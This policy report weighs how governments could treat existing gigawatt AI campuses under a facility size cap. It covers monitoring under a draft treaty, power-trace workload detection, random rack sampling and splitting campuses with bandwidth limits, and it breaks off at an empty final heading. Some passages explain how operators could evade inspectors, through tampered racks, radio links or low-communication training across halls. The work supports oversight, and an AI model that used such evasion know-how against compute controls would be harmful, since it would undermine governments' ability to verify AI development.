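# What to do with existing gigawatt AI campuses under a cap on facility size

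## What a size cap would find already built

A facility cap is a legal maximum on the computing power or electrical power of one AI site. It is one of several proposals to govern advanced AI through the hardware it needs. Developers create an AI model by training, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters, and then use it by inference, which runs the model without changing them. Both run mostly on accelerators, chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A very large training run needs many accelerators at once, with fast links between them, and a collection that large is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of how states might enforce an international AI agreement, notes that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW.

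An agreement of this kind can limit either the total computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), or the speed of computation. A facility cap limits speed. A smaller site can still complete a large run if it has long enough, so the cap mainly delays the run, giving inspectors more time to notice it and governments more time to react.

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is of little use, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts at 8-bit precision, where the H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion. The H100 and the Nvidia chips that replaced it are all twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so their count in H100-equivalents is the same at either precision.

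On this measure, a cap enacted now would come late. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the first site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to September 2024. The record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months, and by mid-June 2026 more than twenty sites in Epoch's series had passed 100,000. The true number is probably higher, since Epoch thinks its database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity.

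A company can still change its plans for an unbuilt campus, but once the campus is running, much of the money spent on it is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. A rule that ended the site's planned use would leave the owner with a stranded asset, property that loses its value early. Lawmakers often respond by grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule, and they sometimes add a sunset clause, a date or condition that ends the exemption. Where they grant no exemption, owners may ask for compensation. In the United States, an owner would argue that the rule is a regulatory taking, a regulation so burdensome that the government must pay as if it had seized the property. A foreign investor might turn to investor-state arbitration, a treaty procedure for claiming damages from a host government.

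### From rack to campus

The measures a government could apply to an existing site depend on how the site is put together, because each one acts on a different layer. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives figures for the inner layers of the company's Fairwater site near Atlanta. A rack there holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators and draws about 140 kW. The accelerators within a rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second and share more than 14 terabytes of memory, so software can treat them almost as one very large chip. Racks stand in rows of about 1,360 kW, which works out to nine or ten racks each.

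Racks are grouped into pods. Accelerators within a pod are connected at full speed, with slower links between pods. The switches and cables that join racks into pods, and pods into a cluster, form the back-end network. At Fairwater this is a two-tier Ethernet network that carries 800 gigabits (a tenth of a terabyte) a second between accelerators. Training across many racks depends on this network because the accelerators must keep exchanging partial results. Inference generally needs it much less, because one rack or a few can hold a finished model. Microsoft put Fairwater's accelerators on two floors to shorten the network's cables, and the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood explains that links through the floor bring more accelerators within reach of the high-speed transceivers.

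A hall is a building, or part of one, with its own power feed, cooling and racks, and the term implies no fixed size. According to Lockwood, the original 100,000 accelerators of Colossus 1 sat in four halls of 25,000 each. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them, a state filing lists four data halls in a single building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts each of the site's eight buildings at 103 MW.

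A campus is a group of such buildings on one site, under one operator, sharing power and network links. The shared power supply may have several parts. Abilene started with a 200 MW substation, large enough for its first two buildings, and later added a 1 GW substation and a gas plant. At Colossus 2, the larger successor to Colossus 1, the owner put batteries beside the first building and gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At Atlanta, Microsoft relies on the grid for its accelerators and has no on-site generation to back them up. Liquid in cold plates usually draws heat from the chips, and chillers or large fans outdoors release it. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, instead cools its halls with air and has no external cooling plant.

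Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration gives any control regime a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. That seems right in principle, but a site with turbines, batteries and a grid connection has several power sources, and the switch would have to be downstream of all of them.

The outermost layer is the network that connects the site to others. Microsoft links its Fairwater campuses to one another and to older supercomputers over a dedicated optical network because, it says, large training jobs are outgrowing what one facility can power and house. Amazon's Project Rainier, the cluster that Anthropic uses, spans three states, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). A cap on each facility would therefore not limit the whole cluster unless another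 rule governed the links between sites.

### The largest operating sites

The table lists the five largest operating sites by IT power, using estimates Epoch AI published in November 2026. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. The last column is each site's IT power divided by its number of H100-equivalents.

| Site | Owner of the hardware | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
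|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 |

These are estimates, and Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The first row is the least certain. At the start of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. The regional utility has since connected the site to its grid, but it remains unclear how much of the equipment installed around Memphis has power (Skidmore, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, 2026).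 Oracle has confirmed the delivery of six buildings at Abilene, totaling 618 MW, and Epoch infers the delivery of the last two from the pace of construction.

Ranked by planned capacity, the largest campuses would be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin at 2,263 MW and New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, both in 2028. Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and an enlarged Colossus 2 follow, each above 1,500 MW. Hyperion has nothing running before 2027 in Epoch's series. Owners sometimes cite more capacity than their installed equipment can support. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, spoke of 1 GW at Colossus 2 when satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to *Spam и Gun Range* on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

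A statute that treated "existing" sites differently would have to set a date and a test for what counts as existing, and both are awkward to set because campuses grow in steps. Abilene went from bare land to eight buildings in about two and a half years, with one or two buildings entering service at a time. At New Carlisle, 18 buildings are in operation, and builders had laid foundations for some of the next 14 by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Meta's site at Aiken rose from 78,000 to 147,000 H100-equivalents in a single entry of Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, dated November 5, 2026. Aiken would have complied with a cap of 100,000 that took effect on November 1, but not with one that took effect a week later.

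The statute would also have to define "one site". Epoch groups buildings that are near each other (usually within 10 km) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. Cleanview, a data vendor, describes Colossus as one campus across four properties in two states, including the power plant, while Epoch lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Crusoe is building a 900 MW site for Microsoft next to the Abilene campus. The two would count as one site under a rule based on distance, but not under a rule based on who owns the accelerators.

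### A worked example

Real sites vary so much that a standard example with fixed numbers is useful. Suppose a 1 GW campus has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents divided equally among ten halls, and the cap is 100,000 per facility. The campus as a whole is at ten times the limit, and each hall counted separately is exactly at it.

The cap in the example is moderate by present standards. The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories, public sites for frontier AI, are each meant to host at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the think tank interface. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a 100 MW data center, about one hall of the example, as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale".

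Accelerators never sustain their peak rate in a real training run, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. The example assumes that they achieve 40% of it. The output of the campus is then

1,000,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second,

and over the 86,400 seconds of a day this comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One hall manages a tenth of that, 3.4 × 10²⁴ a day. The 40% is an assumption and the results scale with it: at 30% the campus would deliver 2.6 × 10²⁵ a day and at 50% it would deliver 4.3 × 10²⁵. The choice of precision matters more. Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, at which the same hardware could perform up to twice as many operations, or 6.8 × 10²⁵ a day at the same utilization. The 16-bit figure is better read as a cautious one.

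The example also assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use. This is about right for current American sites, which range from 0.81 to 1.27 kW in the table above, counting IT power only. Epoch puts the total power of an Abilene building at 147 MW including cooling and other overheads, which raises that site's ratio from 0.81 to about 1.16 kW. Counting racks gives a similar answer. On Epoch's figures, a Blackwell accelerator is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a hall of 100,000 H100-equivalents would contain about 40,000 accelerators in about 550 racks. At 140 kW per rack, the hall would draw 77 MW before cooling, or about 0.77 kW per H100-equivalent.

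The ratio doesn't hold outside that group of sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 2.1 kW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects 3,623,000 H100-equivalents on 1,400 MW, or 0.39 kW each, for a campus still under construction. A cap on power and a cap on computing capacity would therefore cover different sites. Horinger would exceed a limit of 100 MW but not a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A power cap also permits more computing with each generation of chips; with the hardware planned for Shackelford, 100 MW would allow nearly 260,000 H100-equivalents.

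A cap on computing power does not have this defect, but outsiders find it harder to check because satellite images show cooling equipment and generators but not which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its assumptions about the mix of chips there, but changed its power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW. An inspector with access to the racks could identify the chips, which is one reason to expect a computing cap to include inspections.

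The ten equal halls are the most artificial part of the example. Abilene comes closest, with eight nearly identical buildings, but each holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents and would exceed the cap by itself. New Carlisle's 18 buildings average about 45,000 each, well under the cap. One property at Colossus 2 is to hold 330,000 Blackwell accelerators, or more than 800,000 H100-equivalents. Fairwater runs as a single flat network, with no obvious place to divide it.

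### Five ways of treating a site above the cap

The table sets out five options as they would apply to the example.

| Option | What it changes | What stays as built |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the site running under extra monitoring | Control: inspectors and sensors gain access | Hardware, links and permitted use |
| Split it into separately controlled halls | Links: the back-end connections between halls go, and each hall has its own controls | Accelerators, buildings and power supply |
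| Remove accelerators | Hardware: 900,000 of the 1,000,000 H100-equivalents leave | Buildings, power supply and cooling |
| Restrict the site to inference | Permitted use: training stops | Hardware, and possibly the links |
| Place it under international control | Control: an international body decides who may run what | Hardware and links |

Most of the measures needed for existing campuses have already been proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate eight proposals for international agreements, and seven of them provide for on-site inspectors. Five include limits on the bandwidth or latency of links between chips, which splitting a campus would rely on, and four would require an authority's approval before training. The proposals apply these measures to large clusters in general. None of the survey's categories is specific to sites that were lawful when built but exceed a later size limit,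 so applying the measures to such sites is an inference.

The options also differ in whether they satisfy the cap. Only removal brings the whole campus down to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Splitting satisfies the cap if the law counts each hall as a separate facility. The other three options leave the site over the limit and allow it to stay that way.

Governments could combine these options. An inference-only rule is harder to break if the back-end cabling between halls has been removed, because the operator would first have to restore it. Together, the two restrictions would lengthen the breakout time, the interval between a decision to break an agreement and the completion of the forbidden act. Governments could also pair partial removal with international control, for instance by having the owner surrender half the accelerators and an outside body supervise the rest. Splitting the example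 campus would add little once it was down to a single hall's worth of hardware. Monitoring would have to accompany nearly every other choice, because an outsider cannot tell from the rooftop fans whether the racks below are training a model or serving one.

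## The case for leaving large sites running under extra monitoring

The least disruptive way to treat a campus above the cap is to exempt it and send in inspectors. The owner keeps the accelerators, customers keep the services that run on them, and the government has nothing to buy or scrap. But the hardware for a very large training run stays in place, so the exemption's value depends on whether inspectors can tell what that hardware is doing and whether the government will act on what they find.

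The closest published model is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would plausibly cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on such systems. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Article V covers the location of existing chips, and Article VII covers their use. Neither article limits the size of a monitored site, so applying them to a campus above a facility cap is an inference.

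### What the draft treaty asks of a large site

Article V covers any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold to fit the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller group is too slow to be much use for a forbidden run.

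Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must find all its larger groups of chips and bring them into declared facilities. It must also submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and network links, with serial numbers where it has them, and update it at least every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips must give the coalition's technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval. If a country's chips are in too many places to monitor, the same body can order it to consolidate them further.

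The commentary on Article V allows large data centers to stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as they accept monitoring. Under an appendix, monitoring would begin on the first day at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and most of those sites would keep operating. Chips would have to be moved out of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents and out of any site that inspectors could not secure. The example campus, with a million H100-equivalents, would therefore stay where it is, while a university with 500 would have to send its chips to someone else's building and use them remotely.

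Article VII provides for continuous checks at the declared facilities. These checks may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may have to declare the work their chips do, and the technical body may rerun some of it to verify the declaration. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it is off.

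The checks can differ from site to site. Scher and colleagues expect that data centers with a history of frontier training might need closer monitoring, because they could contribute most to a forbidden training run. This is the closest the draft comes to treating the largest campuses differently. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector on site.

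### Consolidation against dispersal

The draft concentrates chips in a few large sites because these are easier to monitor than many small ones. The five largest operating sites hold about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. Under a cap of 100,000 per facility, the same hardware would need at least 49 sites, each with its own inspectors, cameras and perimeter. Leaving chips in place also means inspectors don't have to track them to new sites.

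Small sites are harder to find than large ones because they look like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Scher and colleagues think that sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those of 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

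A facility cap would instead spread chips across more sites. An owner who wants a million H100-equivalents would have to build ten sites, and a regulator who applied both rules could end up ordering chips into facilities that the cap doesn't allow to grow. The draft limits the total computation in a training run rather than its speed, so it can tolerate a very fast site if inspectors know what the site is doing. It limits size only for unmonitored hardware, at 16 H100-equivalents. A facility cap makes more sense if inspectors will sometimes be late or wrong.

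This conflict matters more as the cap gets lower, and so the case for exempting large campuses gets stronger. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a site at the limit still draws about 100 MW, ten times the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, so dispersing the hardware makes more work for inspectors but doesn't hide anything. Under a cap of 10,000, the hardware now in the five largest sites would need nearly 490 locations of about 10 MW each, which is close to the smallest size satellites can find.

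Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the Scher draft includes consolidation. Dispersal also causes less delay than it seems to if the separate sites can train models together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers.

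### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start with the simplest checks immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would establish whether a campus still holds the hardware on its register, but not what the hardware is running. Most of the methods they survey for checking workloads need years of research and development, although they think physical access can often make up for missing technology.

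One of those methods is compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and inspectors verify the log, partly by rerunning a sample of jobs on a cluster that both sides trust. They then check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. This is harder at a large campus, where a forbidden run uses a smaller share of the chip-hours. The example campus performs about 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.1% of that month's chip-hours, and the log would have to be almost perfect to rule one out. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 10% of the chip-hours could go unexplained, which is far more practical.

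Measuring a chip's power draw shows more directly what the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly because each step ends by updating the model's parameters, which inference does not do, and this update produces a distinctive pattern in the current.

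Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or running inference, and fitted a detector to flag anything that looked different. In tests with a small model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result depends on clean reference recordings, so inspectors would have to make sure that the operator ran only permitted work during recording.

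Both experiments used a single chip, whereas the example campus would have about 400,000 Blackwell accelerators. If each had its own probe and the same rate of false alarms, inspectors would receive about 45,000 false alarms an hour. They could respond only when thousands of chips in the same hall raised alarms together, which a large training run would presumably cause. This is plausible, but experiments on a single chip cannot confirm it.

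Other technical checks are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would fingerprint and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Some accelerators have protected areas that could in principle certify what they are running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this use as still needing research.

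Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar judgment in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed. They expect that operators could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Inspectors could add some off-chip devices to existing hardware, which is what an exempt campus would need. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need little preparation, but their value depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal those employees are to the company.

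Owners and governments may resist constant inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a lighter form, in which inspectors visit randomly chosen chips or racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. The example campus has about 5,500 racks. If the operator had tampered with 55 of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But those 55 racks amount to 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Inspectors would therefore have to draw a new sample every few days, and a permanent team on site may be simpler.

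### Monitoring or destruction

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher treaty that would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. They accept that it would protect much better against a country that abandoned the agreement, because that country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure. They still prefer monitoring. Since tracking chips and verifying their use seems feasible to them, they doubt that the extra time is worth losing every service that runs on AI chips. Letting countries keep their chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join.

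Companies would have a similar incentive. An owner that expects to lose nine-tenths of its accelerators has a strong reason to fight the law in court and be slow to provide records, while one that can keep operating has a reason to register early and help inspectors install their equipment. This cooperation matters because several of the monitoring methods rely on the operator's own declarations.

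The main objection is that monitoring leaves the capacity intact. Under the worked example's assumptions, the campus could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10²⁶ in about three days. Cameras and probes can reveal a forbidden run but cannot stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. To deal with open violations, the draft relies on export controls and sanctions, with military force as a last resort.

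Their preference for monitoring carries over only partly to a facility cap. They are willing to leave the chips in place even though they think superintelligence could kill everyone. But they assume strong verification tools and the political will to enforce the rules, and their draft also controls chip production and restricts research. A statute that only capped the size of facilities would have none of these supports. Without them, monitoring is easier to defend as the first measure at every large site, while a government decides what else to do, than as a permanent substitute for the cap.

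### The terms of an exemption

A law that merely allowed existing sites to continue operating would leave most of the important questions unanswered. The table lists six of them, each with the nearest provision in the Scher draft. The last column is an inference from that draft.

| Term | Nearest provision in the draft | What lawmakers would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen size | Register of chips and their network links | Whether to freeze chips, electrical power or computing power |
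| Replacement | Limits on chip production that leave room to replace aging chips | How fast the new chips may be |
| Change of owner | Presumption in favor of tracked sales between member countries | Whether the exemption passes to the buyer |
| Cost of inspectors | Contributions from the governments on the executive council | Whether exempt owners should pay |
| Breach | Power-off where verification fails | When a site loses its exemption for good |
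| Sunset | Unlimited duration, with a review every three years | A date or condition for the end |

A frozen chip count is the easiest limit to inspect, but it does not limit capacity, because the owner can install faster chips. If the owner of the example campus replaced all 400,000 accelerators with ones three times as fast, capacity would rise from 1,000,000 to 3,000,000 H100-equivalents and daily output from 3.4 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁶ FLOP. The campus would go from ten times the cap to thirty times, and an inspector who only counted chips would not detect the change.

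A freeze on electrical power would do little to limit computing capacity, since newer chips need less power for the same work. Of the three limits, only one set in H100-equivalents would keep capacity fixed. The owner could then replace the original 400,000 accelerators with about 133,000 faster ones, and would still save on electricity. The freeze should also cover the back-end network, since faster links can make the same chips more useful for training. A limit in H100-equivalents is less necessary under the Scher draft, because the draft also restricts research into faster chips.

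Lawmakers could go further and forbid owners from replacing hardware at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so a campus under this rule would shrink toward the cap as its hardware wore out. Owners could still use what they had already bought.

The rules also need to cover what happens to an exemption when a site is sold. If the exemption lapses, a lender that takes over a bankrupt owner's campus could be left with a site it can't legally run at full size. If the exemption passes to the buyer, buyers will pay extra for it, and one company could acquire several exempt campuses. The owner and the main user can also be different companies, as at Abilene. The most workable rule is probably to attach the exemption to the site and its registered hardware, and to require any new owner or main user to accept the inspection terms first.

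An exempt site needs inspectors only because it is exempt, so there is a good argument for charging its owner for the inspections. The money should go through the regulator, so that inspectors do not depend on the company they inspect. Owners may reply that permanent access for inspectors is itself a taking.

The rules need a range of penalties for breaches. A failed check may be a false alarm, as Kimpson's experiment shows, so the first response could be to switch off the affected hall until inspectors have examined it. A proven forbidden run would justify ending the exemption, which would force the example campus to give up 900,000 H100-equivalents. If that were the only penalty, a regulator might hesitate to use it for late records or a blocked camera, and owners would know this. The regulator would be more willing to punish these smaller offenses with fines or temporary shutdowns.

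Lawmakers have a technical reason to include a sunset clause, besides the long life of some exemptions in environmental law. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If the trend continued, a campus with frozen hardware could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation after two years. The draft would restrict research to stop this progress, but a facility cap would not, so an exemption without an end date would let the campus train more capable models each year. One remedy is a short exemption that lapses unless the regulator renews it. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip monitoring to take another two to five years to develop, so with a term of about five years, the regulator could base its first renewal decision on whether the technology was ready.

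## The case for splitting a campus into separately controlled halls

Splitting a campus removes some of its ability to carry out a forbidden training run, whereas monitoring leaves that ability in place and relies on inspectors to notice a run in time. The operator cuts the fast links between halls so that no group of accelerators above the cap can train as one machine, but every accelerator keeps working. In the worked example, each of the ten halls would become a separate facility at the cap. The campus could serve about as many users as before, because inference hardly needs the links between halls. Each hall could still train models alone, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about 29 days, compared with about three days for the joined campus.

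Splitting achieves this delay while scrapping only network equipment. The owner keeps the income from inference and from smaller training runs. The main worry is that researchers can now train one model at several sites over links far slower than those inside a cluster, so removing the fastest cables may no longer be enough.

The closest published idea is a limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart describe in their survey of verification methods. Chips would have fast links within a small pod and very slow links to everything outside it. Kulp and colleagues earlier proposed manufacturing chips in fixed sets, but Scher and Thiergart rely on networking equipment, which operators can add to chips already in use. Applying the bandwidth limit to whole halls is this report's inference, and it changes the numbers a great deal.

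### Dividing the campus

The work would start with a map of every link that crosses a proposed boundary, including the back-end network, the storage network, the network administrators use to manage the machines, and any lines to other sites. The boundaries have to follow the cap, which may not match the buildings. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, New Carlisle's buildings could stay linked in pairs, but at Abilene the boundaries would have to run through each building. If the 127,000 H100-equivalents in a building there are divided equally among four data halls, at most three of the halls could stay linked.

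Next, the operator would remove the back-end connections between halls. At Fairwater's 800 gigabits a second per accelerator, the 40,000 accelerators in one hall of the example could send 4 petabytes a second. Networks between buildings usually carry less than the chips could send. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) cites a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 at Meta, which would still let the hall send nearly 0.9 petabytes a second to other halls. After the split, each hall would keep only a slow link for users' requests, the model's answers and routine administration. Scher and Thiergart suggest a device with a physical switch that allows either about 1 megabit a second or a normal speed such as 400 gigabits. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera.

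Each hall would then need its own management system. Microsoft runs its linked sites as one system that assigns jobs to hardware across all of them. On a split campus, each hall would have its own job scheduler, passwords, encryption keys and software update process. No administrator would have access to more than one hall. Each hall would also need its own copies of the models and training data it uses, which would add some cost.

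Inspectors would seal possible routes for new cables, such as conduits, cable trays and openings between floors, and monitor them with cameras. Radio is another risk, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a pod join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing pods in Faraday cages, conductive shields that block radio signals. Shielding an entire hall would take more construction than shielding a pod, but the example campus would need only ten shields.

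Meters on the remaining links would record how much data crosses each boundary in each direction. The gateway described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could be installed on the same links. The halls could keep their shared power supply and cooling plant, so most of the campus would look the same from outside.

### Wiring, control and ownership

The last decision is whether each hall needs a different operator or owner. Separate wiring, separate control and separate ownership give different kinds of protection, and a law that used only the phrase "separate facilities" would not make clear which of them it required.

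| Kind of separation | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Joint training by methods that need fast links | Joint training over slow or hidden links |
| Control | One administrator, or one stolen password, starting a job in every hall | Cooperation between administrators |
| Ownership | One company's management ordering a joint run | A joint run by agreement, by government order, or for a customer who rents several halls |

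Only the wiring sets a physical limit. Separate control makes a violation require more people, any of whom might refuse or report it. Separate ownership adds a commercial motive to do so, since a company gains little by helping a competitor break the law and may gain from exposing it. None of this helps much against a government that has decided to leave an agreement, because it can give the same order to all ten owners.

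Where the owner and the user are different companies, as at Abilene, splitting ownership can also leave one company using the whole campus. Ten companies could each buy a hall and rent it to the same developer. A rule on who may train in more than one hall at a time would address this more directly, without a forced sale. It probably makes sense to separate wiring and control everywhere first, and to require different operators only where one company has broken the rules.

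*Agora* (2026) lists the conditions that ordinary large-scale training relies on: a fast network with a fixed, known layout, uniform accelerators, and a stable pool of hardware that the operator owns. Splitting a campus removes the fast network, and separate ownership would break up the pool. But *Agora* is about training large models collectively over the internet without these conditions. If such methods work well, the links between halls have to be slower.

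### The bandwidth calculation

Scher and Thiergart look for a limit that is high enough for inference and too low for training. A pod that runs a finished model takes in and sends out text, in small units called tokens. In data-parallel training, each pod holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step it must exchange gradients with the other pods. Gradients are the corrections that a training step produces, one for each parameter of the model. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give the size of a full set as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. Dividing by the length of a step gives the bandwidth:

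gradient traffic = parameters × bytes per value ÷ seconds per step.

The inputs come from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. For most of its training, a group of 128 H100s held each copy of the model, so Scher and Thiergart use 128 H100s as their pod. They assume two bytes per value and a step of 6.2 seconds:

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB a second in each direction.

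For inference, they start with a reported speed of 5,000 input tokens a second on 16 GPUs and scale it up to 128. They allow 17 bits per token, enough to number a vocabulary of 128,000:

5,000 ÷ 16 × 128 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB a second.

Models produce output more slowly than they process input, and the output comes to only about 17 KB a second. On these figures, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

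The gap shrinks if the pods compress their gradients and exchange them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, which would cut the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB a second. They base the first factor on experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and the second on a method that compressed gradients by a factor of 117 during fine-tuning, a short further training of a finished model. They acknowledge that multiplying the two factors is imprecise.

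The proposed limit is 1 megabit (125 KB) a second in each direction. This is slightly more than inference needs, and it would slow the low-communication run about a hundredfold. It would also make ordinary work awkward, since a pod would need about 75 days to load Llama. The proposal therefore includes occasional switches to high speed, for example once every 48 hours.

They also check pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This needs less bandwidth than exchanging full gradients. With a deliberately narrow model, 125 KB a second would allow training on 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if compression reduced the data by a factor of 100. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second, roughly 2,000 times the rate with compression.

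Scher and Thiergart call the limit an illustration and want AI developers to help set a real one. Inference speed per chip in larger pods is a major source of error because operators publish little about it. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, so some pods might have to handle text only. But they think tokens would compress to less than one bit each, which would allow a lower limit. They rate the approach as highly feasible within two years and think better training methods are unlikely to close the gap entirely.

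### From a pod to a hall

Their limit of 125 KB a second applies to a pod of 128 chips, and a regulator could not simply copy it to a hall of 100,000. Under that limit, the hall could handle only about as much text as one or two busy pods. A hall in the example is equivalent to about 780 pods, and its input at full load would be 66 MB (about 530 megabits) a second.

Gradient traffic does not grow in the same way, because the hall can add up the gradients from all its pods internally and send out a single set. At the same step length, it therefore needs no more external bandwidth than one pod. Conventional training would still need 131 GB a second, about 2,000 times as much as inference, but the low-communication version would need 13.1 MB a second, a fifth of what the hall needs for inference. A link fast enough to serve all the hall's users would also be fast enough for low-communication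 joint training.

Regulators could instead limit every pod inside the hall, as Scher and Thiergart intended. That would prevent large-scale training and amount to an inference-only rule. Splitting is meant to let each hall train by itself, so the limit has to apply at the hall's outer boundary.

A bandwidth limit only has to slow joint training across ten halls tenfold, not a hundredfold, to remove any reason to attempt it, because ten halls can train at most ten times as fast as one. Outgoing data could also have a separate limit that is five times tighter. Training needs about the same bandwidth in both directions, while a hall that serves text sends out much less than it takes in, about 106 megabits a second at full load.

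Pipeline parallelism is less of a concern. Suppose the ten halls shared a model ten times as large as Llama, with the narrow design and hundredfold compression from the earlier check. At 530 megabits a second, they could process about 660,000 tokens a second. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter for each token, a single hall could process about 1.6 million, so the ten halls together would be slower than one hall alone.

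### Training over slow links

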